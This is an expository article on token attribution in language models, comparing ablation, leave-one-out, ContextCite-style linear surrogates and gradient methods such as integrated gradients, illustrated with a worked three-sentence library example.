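# How much each token matters to a language model: removal, gradient and Shapley methods, and what they cost

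## What it means for a token to have a value

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the units it reads and writes, usually words or parts of words. The model's context, which is the text it is given before it responds, can contain many thousands of them. Token attribution assigns a number to each of those tokens, or to each sentence or passage, for how much it contributed to the model's output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used such numbers to check generated statements, to cut a context down to its relevant parts before asking again, and to find text that an attacker had planted.

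Three families of methods assign values to tokens. One removes tokens and measures how the output changes, another measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each token, and the third divides the output's score among the tokens using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Attribution methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The survey traces many such disagreements to choices that users of the methods rarely see, including what the value is supposed to measure.

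### From tokens to probabilities

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares ways to do this on the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into single letters gives a long sequence of 36 tokens. Splitting it into words gives only 7, but this requires an enormous vocabulary, which still has no entries for new words. Current models therefore use common fragments of words, with single characters as a fallback. For example, Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* shows the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" split into eight tokens, with "Krusty" becoming "Kr" and "usty".

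A language model represents each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table. The model also needs information about each token's position, since otherwise word order would make no difference. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. The layer computes a weight for each earlier token, with the weights summing to one, and adds up those tokens' vectors in these proportions. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side. A small network then reworks the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one number per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A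 Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

The whole computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. For the Krusty Krab question, the most likely next token was "No", with a log-probability of −1.018. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −1.018 corresponds to a probability of about 36%.

A backward pass starts from a single number at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find how much that number would change per tiny change in each intermediate value. The derivative has to stop at the embeddings because tokens are discrete. No text contains slightly more of the word "apple", but the numbers in its embedding can change by any amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that one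 forward and one backward pass cover every input at once.

### The score of a fixed response

Most responses are longer than one token. A model writes them one token at a time, each conditioned on the context and on the response so far, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a context x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_L,

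log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their log-probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39. The response's score is their sum, −2.30, which is the logarithm of 0.1. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

The response stays fixed while the context changes. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores the response once and scores each of its tokens, given the same preceding response tokens, under both the original context and an altered one. Generating a new response for each context would mean comparing two different texts. Scoring a stored response also takes less compute than generating one. In a transformer of this kind, the prediction for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so a single forward pass over the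 context and response yields every term of the sum.

If the context is split into pieces and S is any selection of them, F(S) is the score when only the pieces in S are present. Sarpong and Commey call such a function a value function. They consider it often the most consequential choice in methods based on the Shapley value, because it requires deciding what "absent" means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the absent text. Liang and colleagues overwrite it with a token that normally marks the end of a text, which keeps every other token in its original position.

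For convenience, we subtract the response's log-probability under an empty context, so that F of the empty set is 0 and F(S) is the gain from the pieces in S. Subtracting this constant doesn't change how any two selections compare. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) averages the same gain over the answer's tokens to measure how much an answer depends on the supplied text.

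### A value is relative to the score

A token has a value only relative to the number someone chose to explain, and choosing a different number can reverse the conclusion about that token.

The narrowest score is the log-probability of one output token. With the eight-token question above and a six-token response, Mindful Modeler counts 48 values, one for each pair of input and output tokens. Scoring the whole response leaves eight values, one for each input token. The response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so the effects of removing an input token can cancel. A word that makes the first half of a response more likely and the second half less likely may have a value near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also allow scoring a single statement within the response, with everything before it held fixed.

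Log-probability measures the model's confidence in a particular wording, but users often care instead about whether the answer is right. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the log-probability drops by half a nat, but the answer is still right. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, argue for correctness as the standard. They define a passage as necessary if the model answers wrongly without it, and as sufficient if a small selection containing it is enough to recover the right answer.

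The main example from Trinh and colleagues shows a problem that neither score solves by itself. A passage of software documentation correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of a programming library. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage hardly changes the answer, so the passage gets a value near zero although it is relevant and true. Measuring whether the answer is correct doesn't help, because the model also answers correctly without the passage. Trinh and colleagues avoid this problem by running their correctness test on a version of the model that has not been trained on the material. A low value from an ordinary model remains ambiguous, because the text may be irrelevant or the model may already have learned what it says.

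Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that cause a model to generate a statement from the sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence in its context and writes something false, the sentence caused the false statement, but nothing in the context supports it. All the values discussed here concern causes. The pieces can also be training examples instead of parts of a prompt, with the error of the model trained on them as the score, as in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026).

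### Three questions about one token

Suppose the score is settled. "How much does this token matter?" can still mean at least three things.

A token's value can mean how much F changes when the token is removed, calculated as F with everything present minus F with everything except that token. The difference is measured in nats, and the removal is something a person can actually carry out. Each comparison takes another run of the model, which Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, consider usually too much computation while a system is serving users.

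A token's value can mean how sensitive the output is to that token. This is a derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the token's embedding moves slightly from its current value. Its unit is nats per unit of embedding.

A token's value can also mean the share of the result we should credit to it. The shares of all the tokens must add up to the score with every token present minus the score with none present.

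Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A model predicts capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the total is $115,000. The total is more sensitive to the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar, so any extra dollar should go there. But the first contributes more, producing $105,000 of the total compared with $10,000 from the second. Both rankings are correct. An appendix to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, uses the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂), for which the two measures disagree completely when both inputs are zero. The output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine, but the slope is zero with respect to X₂ and 1 with respect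 to X₁.

In the investment model, removal and share agree, since taking out the first investment loses exactly the $105,000 it contributed. They agree because the effects add up. Suppose instead that a deposit box holds 100 coins and opens only with two keys together. Losing either key leaves you without all 100 coins, so removal gives each key a value of 100, for a total of 200. Shares have to sum to 100, and since the keys play identical roles, 50 each is the natural split. When the roles are unequal, no split is obvious, so deciding what each key deserves requires a rule, which people can dispute.

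A score's sensitivity to a token also differs from the effect of removing that token. When a falls from 3 to 0, a² falls by 9, but its slope of 6 at a = 3 would predict a fall of 18. Removing a token is a similarly large step, and Liang and colleagues built their method around the fact that slopes measured at the original input generally cannot reproduce the change in score that masking causes.

A good division of the total also doesn't reliably predict what a change to the input would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a class of methods that includes well-known ways of dividing a total among inputs, two models can receive the same attributions for an input and still behave in arbitrarily different ways when that input changes. For questions about small changes near the input, a plain gradient is often more reliable. The shares are still valid as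 a division of the total, but this limitation is a reason to decide which question to answer before choosing a method.

An attention weight is a mixing proportion inside one head. It does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, and it is not a change in the score, a slope or a share of a total. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different weights could yield the same prediction. However, the forward pass computes these weights anyway, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, obtained good predictions of removal effects from them by learning how much to rely on each head.

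### A small example to score

One invented case is enough to make the methods disagree. The context has three pieces:

- a: "The library closes at nine on Fridays."
- b: "On Fridays the library's closing time is nine."
- c: "When does the library close on Friday?"

Sentences a and b state the same fact, and c is the question. Each counts as a single token. Grouping tokens this way is common, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also work mostly with sentences. They always keep the user's question, but here it can be removed like the other sentences.

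The fixed response is the right answer, "nine". F is the gain in its log-probability, in nats, over an empty context.

| Facts present | F without c | F with c |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 2 | 8 |
| b only | 2 | 8 |
| a and b | 2 | 8 |

Suppose "nine" has a probability of 1 in 5,000 when the context is empty. A statement of the closing time alone makes the word about seven times more likely, which is still well under 1%. With both the statement and the question, the gain of 8 nats multiplies the starting probability by almost 3,000, to about 60%. The question alone leaves the probability unchanged. In a real model, the word "when" would probably make times of day somewhat more likely, but the example sets that effect to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

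Real documents sometimes state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables, and looked for copies of the needed fact outside the location that the benchmark had marked as its source. They found copies for 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark, and a check by two human reviewers suggested that the true rate was higher. They also found copies for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which give the same figure in several statements. Masking one location tests whether the answer depends on that location, and masking every copy tests whether it depends on the fact, but neither test can identify which copy the model used.

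## Removing tokens and measuring the change

Removal methods run the model again with some tokens missing from the context and compare the new score of the fixed response with the original score. Each run is called an ablation. A transformer has no built-in way to treat a token as absent, so an ablation must either join the remaining tokens together or replace the missing ones, and the choice affects the result.

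### What "removed" can mean

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) illustrates masking with the sentence "He is a green hand", which calls someone a novice. Deleting "green" leaves "He is a hand". Replacing it with a placeholder token gives "He is a ___ hand". Blocking attention keeps all five words but stops other positions from attending to "green". Substituting another word that fits could give "He is a skilled hand", which means nearly the opposite. Each method compares the original with a different alternative, so the four changes in score may differ.

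Deleting text shows how the model would have responded to a prompt that never contained it, which is often what a user wants to know. Deletion also moves every later token forward and puts words that were far apart next to each other. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text, but it can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The change in score then reflects both the loss of the second sentence and the new meaning of the third. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes an attribution software library that partly addresses this problem by letting users group pieces that belong together, such as a name and its pronoun, and remove them as one unit with one joint value.

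Replacing a token with a placeholder keeps the other tokens in their positions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) overwrites the question tokens given to a vision-language model with the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length. But a model that writes from left to right has never learned to read padding as missing information, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The same holds for an embedding of all zeros. A diffusion language model does learn what a mask means, because it is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* claims that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unlike the training data. That is plausible for a model trained with such a token but doubtful for any other. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input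 marginalization* (2020), zeroing embeddings gave high scores to punctuation and the word "to", probably more because the input was unusual than because those tokens were important.

Blocking attention to a token leaves the text and the positions unchanged. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, lower the attention scores that a token receives, anywhere from fully present to fully suppressed. They note that there is no agreed way to do this for parts of a context. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, explored a version that takes less compute, setting the attention weights to zero in a single layer. Unless that layer is the first, earlier layers have already copied some of the token's information to other positions, where it stays available. The result therefore measures what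 one layer takes from the token, which may be much less than what the whole model uses.

### Plausible substitutes

The fourth option keeps the text fluent. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a smaller model trained to fill in blanks. It starts from random importance scores. In each round it replaces a random 30% of the context tokens and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. If the probability falls, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose it. ReAGent stops once it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the model being explained still ranks the target among its three most likely next tokens. In one test prompt, a traveller arrives in Tennessee and later mentions staying in a favourite city, and the model continues with "Nashville". ReAGent gives high scores to "Tennessee" and "city" and mostly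 low scores to a distracting sentence about a phone call.

Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six GPT and OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. It beat seven other attribution methods in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons of faithfulness, meaning how well the scores match what the model relies on. It is less clear whether the fluent substitutes from RoBERTa explain this result. On all six models, random vocabulary tokens did better as substitutes on one of the two faithfulness measures, which corrupts the important tokens and checks how much the output changes. But with random tokens ReAGent needed an average of more than 3,000 rounds on every model, compared with 108 to 364 with RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's clearest benefit was reducing computation.

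Any single substitute also brings information of its own. Replacing "green" with "skilled" takes away one claim and adds another, so the fall in score measures the difference between two words. Averaging over many substitutes reduces this dependence. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* averages over likely replacements, and Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over the entire vocabulary. For a context x and a response y, their value for the token at position i is

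A(i) = log p(y | x) − log Σᵥ p(v | the rest of x) · p(y | x with v at position i).

The sum weights each candidate token v by how well it fits the rest of the context. It includes the original token, so a word that is easy to guess from its context gets a value near zero, even if the response depends on it. A value is negative when the response would be more likely with other words in that position. Shilpika and colleagues tested a prompt that labelled its text "Passage", to which Llama-3.2-1B had given a muddled answer. The second half of the label, "age", had a negative value, and changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. Computing the sum as written takes a lot of computation because it requires a score for every vocabulary entry at every position.

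*Noiser* (2025) argues that even small changes can take a text outside the range that a model has learned to handle. It therefore perturbs the embeddings only with noise too weak to change the prediction. This keeps the input realistic but no longer shows what would happen without the token. Deletion is a reasonable default for sentences because it is clear what deleting a sentence means. For single words, it is worth repeating the measurement with a second removal method to see whether the ranking holds.

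### Leave-one-out

The simplest removal method takes out one token at a time. It is known as leave-one-out or occlusion. If N is the full context, the value of token i is

LOO(i) = F(N) − F(N without i).

Measuring the effect of removing each token from a context of n tokens takes n ablated runs and one run on the original, although Liaw and colleagues can estimate all n effects from fewer runs under certain assumptions. Bau Lab's course notes *Week 7* treat ablation as the ground truth for checking other methods. Leave-one-out is exact only for the effect of removing a single token from an otherwise complete context.

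In the library example, F is 8 with all three sentences present. The values are:

- a: 8 − F(b, c) = 8 − 8 = 0
- b: 8 − F(a, c) = 8 − 8 = 0
- c: 8 − F(a, b) = 8 − 2 = 6

The drops in score from removing one sentence at a time sum to 6 nats, although the three sentences together raise the score by 8. Removing either of the two sentences that state the closing time doesn't change the score, because the other still states it. Removing both lowers the score by the full 8 nats.

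Both zeros are correct, since deleting either sentence alone changes nothing. But someone who used leave-one-out to shorten the context might delete every sentence with a value of zero and lose the answer. Rescoring after each deletion prevents this, because once a is gone, the value of b rises from 0 to 8.

A zero also doesn't show that the model didn't use the sentence, because it may have processed both copies and combined them. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of assuming that an input went unused because it can be removed without changing the output. They instead train a small model to decide which tokens can be removed, using the hidden layers of the model being explained.

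Grouping a and b into one unit gives the repeated fact its credit, but the total is now too high: the pair has a value of 8 and the question a value of 6, which add up to 14. The fact and the question add little without each other, so leave-one-out counts most of the gain twice. In general, the method undercounts pieces that can replace each other and overcounts pieces that need each other.

Removing two tokens at a time would reveal a single duplicate, but a context of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and a fact stated three times would still be missed. Wei and colleagues use a sample of pairs in one version of AttriCoT, their method for reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before an answer. The basic version deletes each step or input sentence once. After each deletion, one forward pass gives the new log-probability of every later step, so the number of runs grows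 only in proportion to the number of steps. AttriCoT then fits a linear model to the measured changes. In tests on grade-school mathematics problems, it improved on an earlier sentence-masking method by up to 30%, as measured by the effect of removing high-scoring steps.

### Removing many pieces at random

If a fact appears twice, removing many pieces at random will sometimes take out both copies. It is harder to turn the resulting scores into one value per piece. Researchers usually do this by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates how the language model responds to removals. A linear surrogate has one weight per piece, and these weights serve as the values.

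LIME, an early and widely used method of this kind, removes random sets of features from an input, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. It gives more influence to ablations that resemble the original input, so its weights describe the model's behaviour when little is missing. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts the idea to generated text and treats all ablations equally:

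1. Split the context into d pieces, usually sentences, and draw a random mask that keeps each piece with probability 1/2.
2. Delete the other pieces and compute the probability p of the fixed response.
3. Convert p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat for n masks and fit a linear model to the n results using Lasso regression.

The logit is used because a linear model can predict any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The logit almost equals the log-probability when p is small, and rises without limit as p approaches 1. In the library example, the gain of 8 nats becomes about 8.9 on the logit scale.

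Lasso chooses an intercept b and weights w₁ to w_d that minimise

Σⱼ (logit pⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if mask j keeps piece i and 0 otherwise. The first part is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits a response that depends on a few sentences in a long context. If only k of the d pieces matter, the number of masks needed grows roughly with k · log d, so a much longer context requires only slightly more runs.

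In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. The linear surrogate uses 32 ablations, about a third of the number leave-one-out would need. Two sentences are mainly responsible for the answer, and the surrogate fits well because removing both has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

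In their main evaluation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about entire Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news articles. They ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations and measured how far the log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also tested whether the summed scores of the remaining sentences could rank the effects of random ablations. Even with 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs as this on the Wikipedia articles, which had 166 sentences on average. The ranking test, unlike the deletion test, somewhat favours ContextCite because it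 uses the same kind of random ablation that the surrogate learned from.

When the pieces were single words instead of sentences, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its scores predicted the effects of random ablations less accurately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Each surrogate describes only one context and its response, so a new example requires new ablations.

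Removal can also miss a source when an earlier part of the response repeats its information. Suppose a model reads that someone was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain only the second sentence, we delete the source but keep the first sentence fixed. The model can still work out the age from the first sentence, so deleting the source may have little effect.

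### The example under a linear fit

The library example has only eight selections of sentences, so it needs no sampling. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight, with an intercept and no Lasso penalty, gives weights of 2.5 for a, 2.5 for b and 4.5 for c.

Each weight is an average of four differences. Adding a raises F by 2 if nothing else is present, by 8 if only c is present, and by 0 in the two cases where b is present, for an average of 2.5. Adding c raises F by 0 if nothing else is present and by 6 in the other three cases, for an average of 4.5. The repeated fact now gets credit because half of the comparisons for each copy leave out the other copy.

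The weights sum to 9.5, however, and the true total is 8. Least squares minimises the error over all eight selections and nothing forces it to reproduce the difference between the full and the empty context. The Shapley value averages the same differences with other proportions, chosen so that the total comes out right. With an intercept of −1, the surrogate makes these predictions:

| Sentences present | Actual F | Linear prediction |
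|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 |
| a or b alone | 2 | 1.5 |
| a and b | 2 | 4 |
| c alone | 0 | 3.5 |
| c with a or b | 8 | 6 |
| all three | 8 | 8.5 |

The fit's largest error is for the question alone, where it predicts a gain of 3.5 nats and the actual gain is 0. It also predicts a loss of 2.5 nats from deleting one copy of the fact and 5 from deleting both, while the actual losses are 0 and 8. The weights are reasonable averages, but they are misleading when used to predict the effect of any particular deletion.

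Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to work poorly when many sources contain the same information. They recommend leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking the surrogate's predictions against them. This takes a few extra runs and can reveal errors like those in the table.

### Can a transformer be additive?

A linear surrogate assumes that each piece of the input contributes a fixed amount, whatever else is present. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers cannot behave this way on all inputs, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

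The proof uses inputs that repeat a single token. Suppose an additive model for film reviews gives the word "perfect" a weight of 1.5. Two copies must then score 3 and three copies 4.5. But attention weights sum to one, so a head that averages identical vectors returns the same vector, however many there are. The first layer therefore produces the same output for one "perfect" as for three. The next layer also receives identical vectors, so the same holds for every later layer.

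The proof leaves out the position information that real models use. With it, a network could in principle count the copies, but it would have to undo the effect of the softmax for every possible sequence. Leemann and colleagues consider this unrealistic for networks of reasonable size. To test it, they trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models to classify artificial texts made from ten words, each of which contributed a fixed amount to the correct score. When the test texts repeated "perfect", the transformers' output hardly changed with the number of copies, while simpler networks without attention followed the increase in the correct score well.

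Linear weights can still be useful, although the theorem is a serious objection to reading them as exact effects. It rules out a transformer that is additive over all sequences, but a surrogate only has to approximate the model on selections from one context. The ContextCite results show that a linear surrogate often can when the pieces are sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point to sparsity as the reason, since most statements depend on a handful of sources, even in a long context. With so few relevant pieces, there are fewer interactions for a linear model to miss.

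Their evidence for sparsity is incomplete, though, because they counted a source as relevant only if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. By that test, sentences a and b in the library example are both irrelevant. The count therefore misses repeated facts, which are also where the theorem predicts trouble. Yuan and colleagues found further copies of the needed fact for about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark, which suggests that such repetition is not rare.

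Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers. The value v is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines how much the token counts relative to others. The prediction is an average of the values, weighted by a softmax of the importances. In a film review, "the" can have a positive value but little effect on the prediction, because more important words outweigh it. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. But it did only about as well as SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, on a test that uses just the ranking of tokens, so additive scores seem to misjudge the size of effects more than their order.

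SLALOM would handle the repetition in the library example, but not the combination of sentence a with the question. It handles the repetition because averaging two identical facts gives the same result as one. But an average cannot exceed its largest component. Sentence a alone scores 2 and the question alone scores 0, so SLALOM must score the two together between 0 and 2, while the actual score is 8. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases or sentences, and they recommend it only for models with attention-like behaviour.

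Bau Lab concludes from the additivity result that users should prefer gradient methods to LIME and SHAP for transformers. Leemann and colleagues' experiments don't support this advice. A gradient is also a linear approximation, and in their ranking test the gradient methods did far worse than both LIME and SHAP.

### Predictions at earlier positions

Some ablations take almost no extra computation. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind most text generators, the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The results at the end of the first sentence are therefore the same as if the text had stopped there. One forward pass over n tokens gives the results for n texts, each cut off after a different token.

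*Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) explains text classifiers built on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B by applying the classifier's final step at every position instead of only at the last one. A token's value is the prediction at its position minus the prediction at the position before it. The values add up to the total change in the prediction, because each intermediate prediction is added in one difference and subtracted in the next.

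For the library example in the order a, b, c, the running scores are 0, 2, 2 and 8, which gives values of 2, 0 and 6. These sum to 8, but they depend heavily on the order. If b came first, its value would be 2 and a's would be 0. If the question, c, came first, followed by a and b, the values would be 0 for c, 8 for a and 0 for b. A single pass shows only what each piece adds to the text before it, so it can't give the score for a selection such as b and c without a.

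Kariyappa and colleagues therefore also run the classifier on several randomly masked versions of the text. Each run yields a prediction at every position, so a few runs cover many selections of tokens. They approximate Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to all these predictions. On seven classification tasks, this version gave better attributions than the single pass and earlier methods. They treat the intermediate predictions as approximations to predictions on masked text, with an error that varies with the position, the length of the input and the model.

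The saving in computation is smaller for responses longer than one token. For a one-token response such as "nine", the model's next-token probabilities at the end of each sentence already contain the required scores. In a longer response, the predictions for later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so the model has to process the response separately after each shortened context, although it can reuse its computation on the context itself.

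## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

One backward pass gives the gradient of the score with respect to every token's embedding, so gradient methods don't need altered contexts. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and removing a token is a large change. Most of the methods below are designed to account for this difference.

### The slope at one token

Let eᵢ be the embedding of token i, a vector of d numbers. The gradient of the score at that token is the vector of its d partial derivatives:

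gᵢ = ∂F/∂eᵢ

Since users want a single value per token, they have to reduce this vector to a number.

One way to reduce the gradient gᵢ to a single number is to take its length, the norm ‖gᵢ‖, which researchers often call saliency. If the embedding moves a tiny distance in the direction that changes the score most, the score changes by about the norm times that distance. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the response from one that works against it.

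The other option is gradient times input, the dot product gᵢ · eᵢ, which estimates how much the score would fall if the token were removed. If the score were a linear function of the embedding, moving the embedding from eᵢ to a reference vector rᵢ would lower the score by exactly gᵢ · (eᵢ − rᵢ). Gradient times input is the case where the reference is all zeros. The result can be positive or negative and is measured in nats.

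A token can have a large gradient norm but a gradient times input of zero. Suppose its embedding has two entries, (0.5, −1), and the gradient is (2, 1). The norm is about 2.2, so the score is sensitive to this token. But gradient times input is 1 − 1 = 0, because shrinking the embedding to zero would lower the score through the first entry and raise it equally through the second.

### Saturation

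The straight-line estimate fails badly where the score has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method assigns x no importance, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

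Gradients can similarly underestimate effects when a language model is confident. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and z is the difference between their logits, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. If the favoured token has probability p, its log-probability has slope 1 − p with respect to z. At p = 0.99, z is about 4.6 and the slope is 0.01, which predicts that setting z to zero would lower the log-probability by 0.05 nats. The actual drop is 0.68 nats, because the probability falls to one half.

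Repeated facts also cause saturation. In the library example, two sentences state the closing time, and when one is present, small changes to the other don't change the score.

Even without saturation, a gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in an embedding, and no other token's embedding is that close. Replacing "green" with "skilled", or with a padding token, moves the embedding far enough that the gradient may change many times along the way.

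### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed measuring the slope at many points between an uninformative reference input and the real one, and averaging. Their method is called integrated gradients. Write x for the real input and x′ for the reference input, each as one long list of embedding entries. The contribution of entry i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

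As α goes from 0 to 1, all entries move along a straight line from the reference to the input. A token's value is the sum of the contributions from the entries of its embedding. In the example that flattens at 1, as x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a contribution of 1, which is the entire output.

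The contributions always add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference. To see why, let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at a fraction α of the way. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the contributions on the right. The contributions therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

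This argument does not require a straight path. If the tokens were switched on one after another, the values would still add up, but they would depend on the order, as the running scores of Progressive Inference do. The reason to use a straight path is symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal values to two inputs that play the same role and have the same starting and final values.

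The choice of reference input is less settled. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings and zero is the shortest possible. They acknowledge that an all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to valid text. The points along the path don't either, so the average includes slopes at points the model wasn't trained on. Changing the reference changes both the total to be divided among the tokens and each token's share.

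The method can still reveal useful facts about a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. It gave the words "how many" credit for predictions of a numeric answer, as one would hope, but it also gave the name "charles" credit for a prediction of yes or no, an association the network had learned by accident.

In practice, the integral is approximated by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5% of the integral, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the contributions roughly add up to the difference in score, and raising m if they don't.

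### The library example with dials

The library example so far has only eight possible selections of sentences, and a derivative needs something that varies smoothly. So let each sentence have a dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and define

F = (xₐ + x_b − xₐx_b)(2 + 6x_c)

This formula reproduces all eight scores. The first bracket is 1 if either copy of the fact is present. The second is 2 without the question and 8 with it. The slopes are

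- a: (1 − x_b)(2 + 6x_c)
- b: (1 − xₐ)(2 + 6x_c)
- c: 6(xₐ + x_b − xₐx_b)

For integrated gradients, the reference has all dials at 0 and the path turns them up together, so that each stands at t.

| Setting of all three dials | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slope for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| average from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At the full input, the gradient is 0 for each copy of the fact and 6 for the question, the same as leave-one-out. Halfway along the path, the gradient equals the weights of the least-squares surrogate. Its average over the whole path is the integral from t = 0 to t = 1 of 2 + 4t − 6t² for each copy and 12t − 6t² for the question. These averages are 2 for each copy and 4 for the question, so each copy gets some credit and, unlike the surrogate's weights, they add up to 8.

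A coarse sum can give inaccurate values and still pass the recommended check. With five points, at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, the values are 1.76, 1.76 and 4.56. Each is off by 12% or more, but the errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the total of 8.08 is within 1% of the true one. Moving the five points to the middle of their intervals gives 2.02, 2.02 and 4.02 with the same amount of computation.

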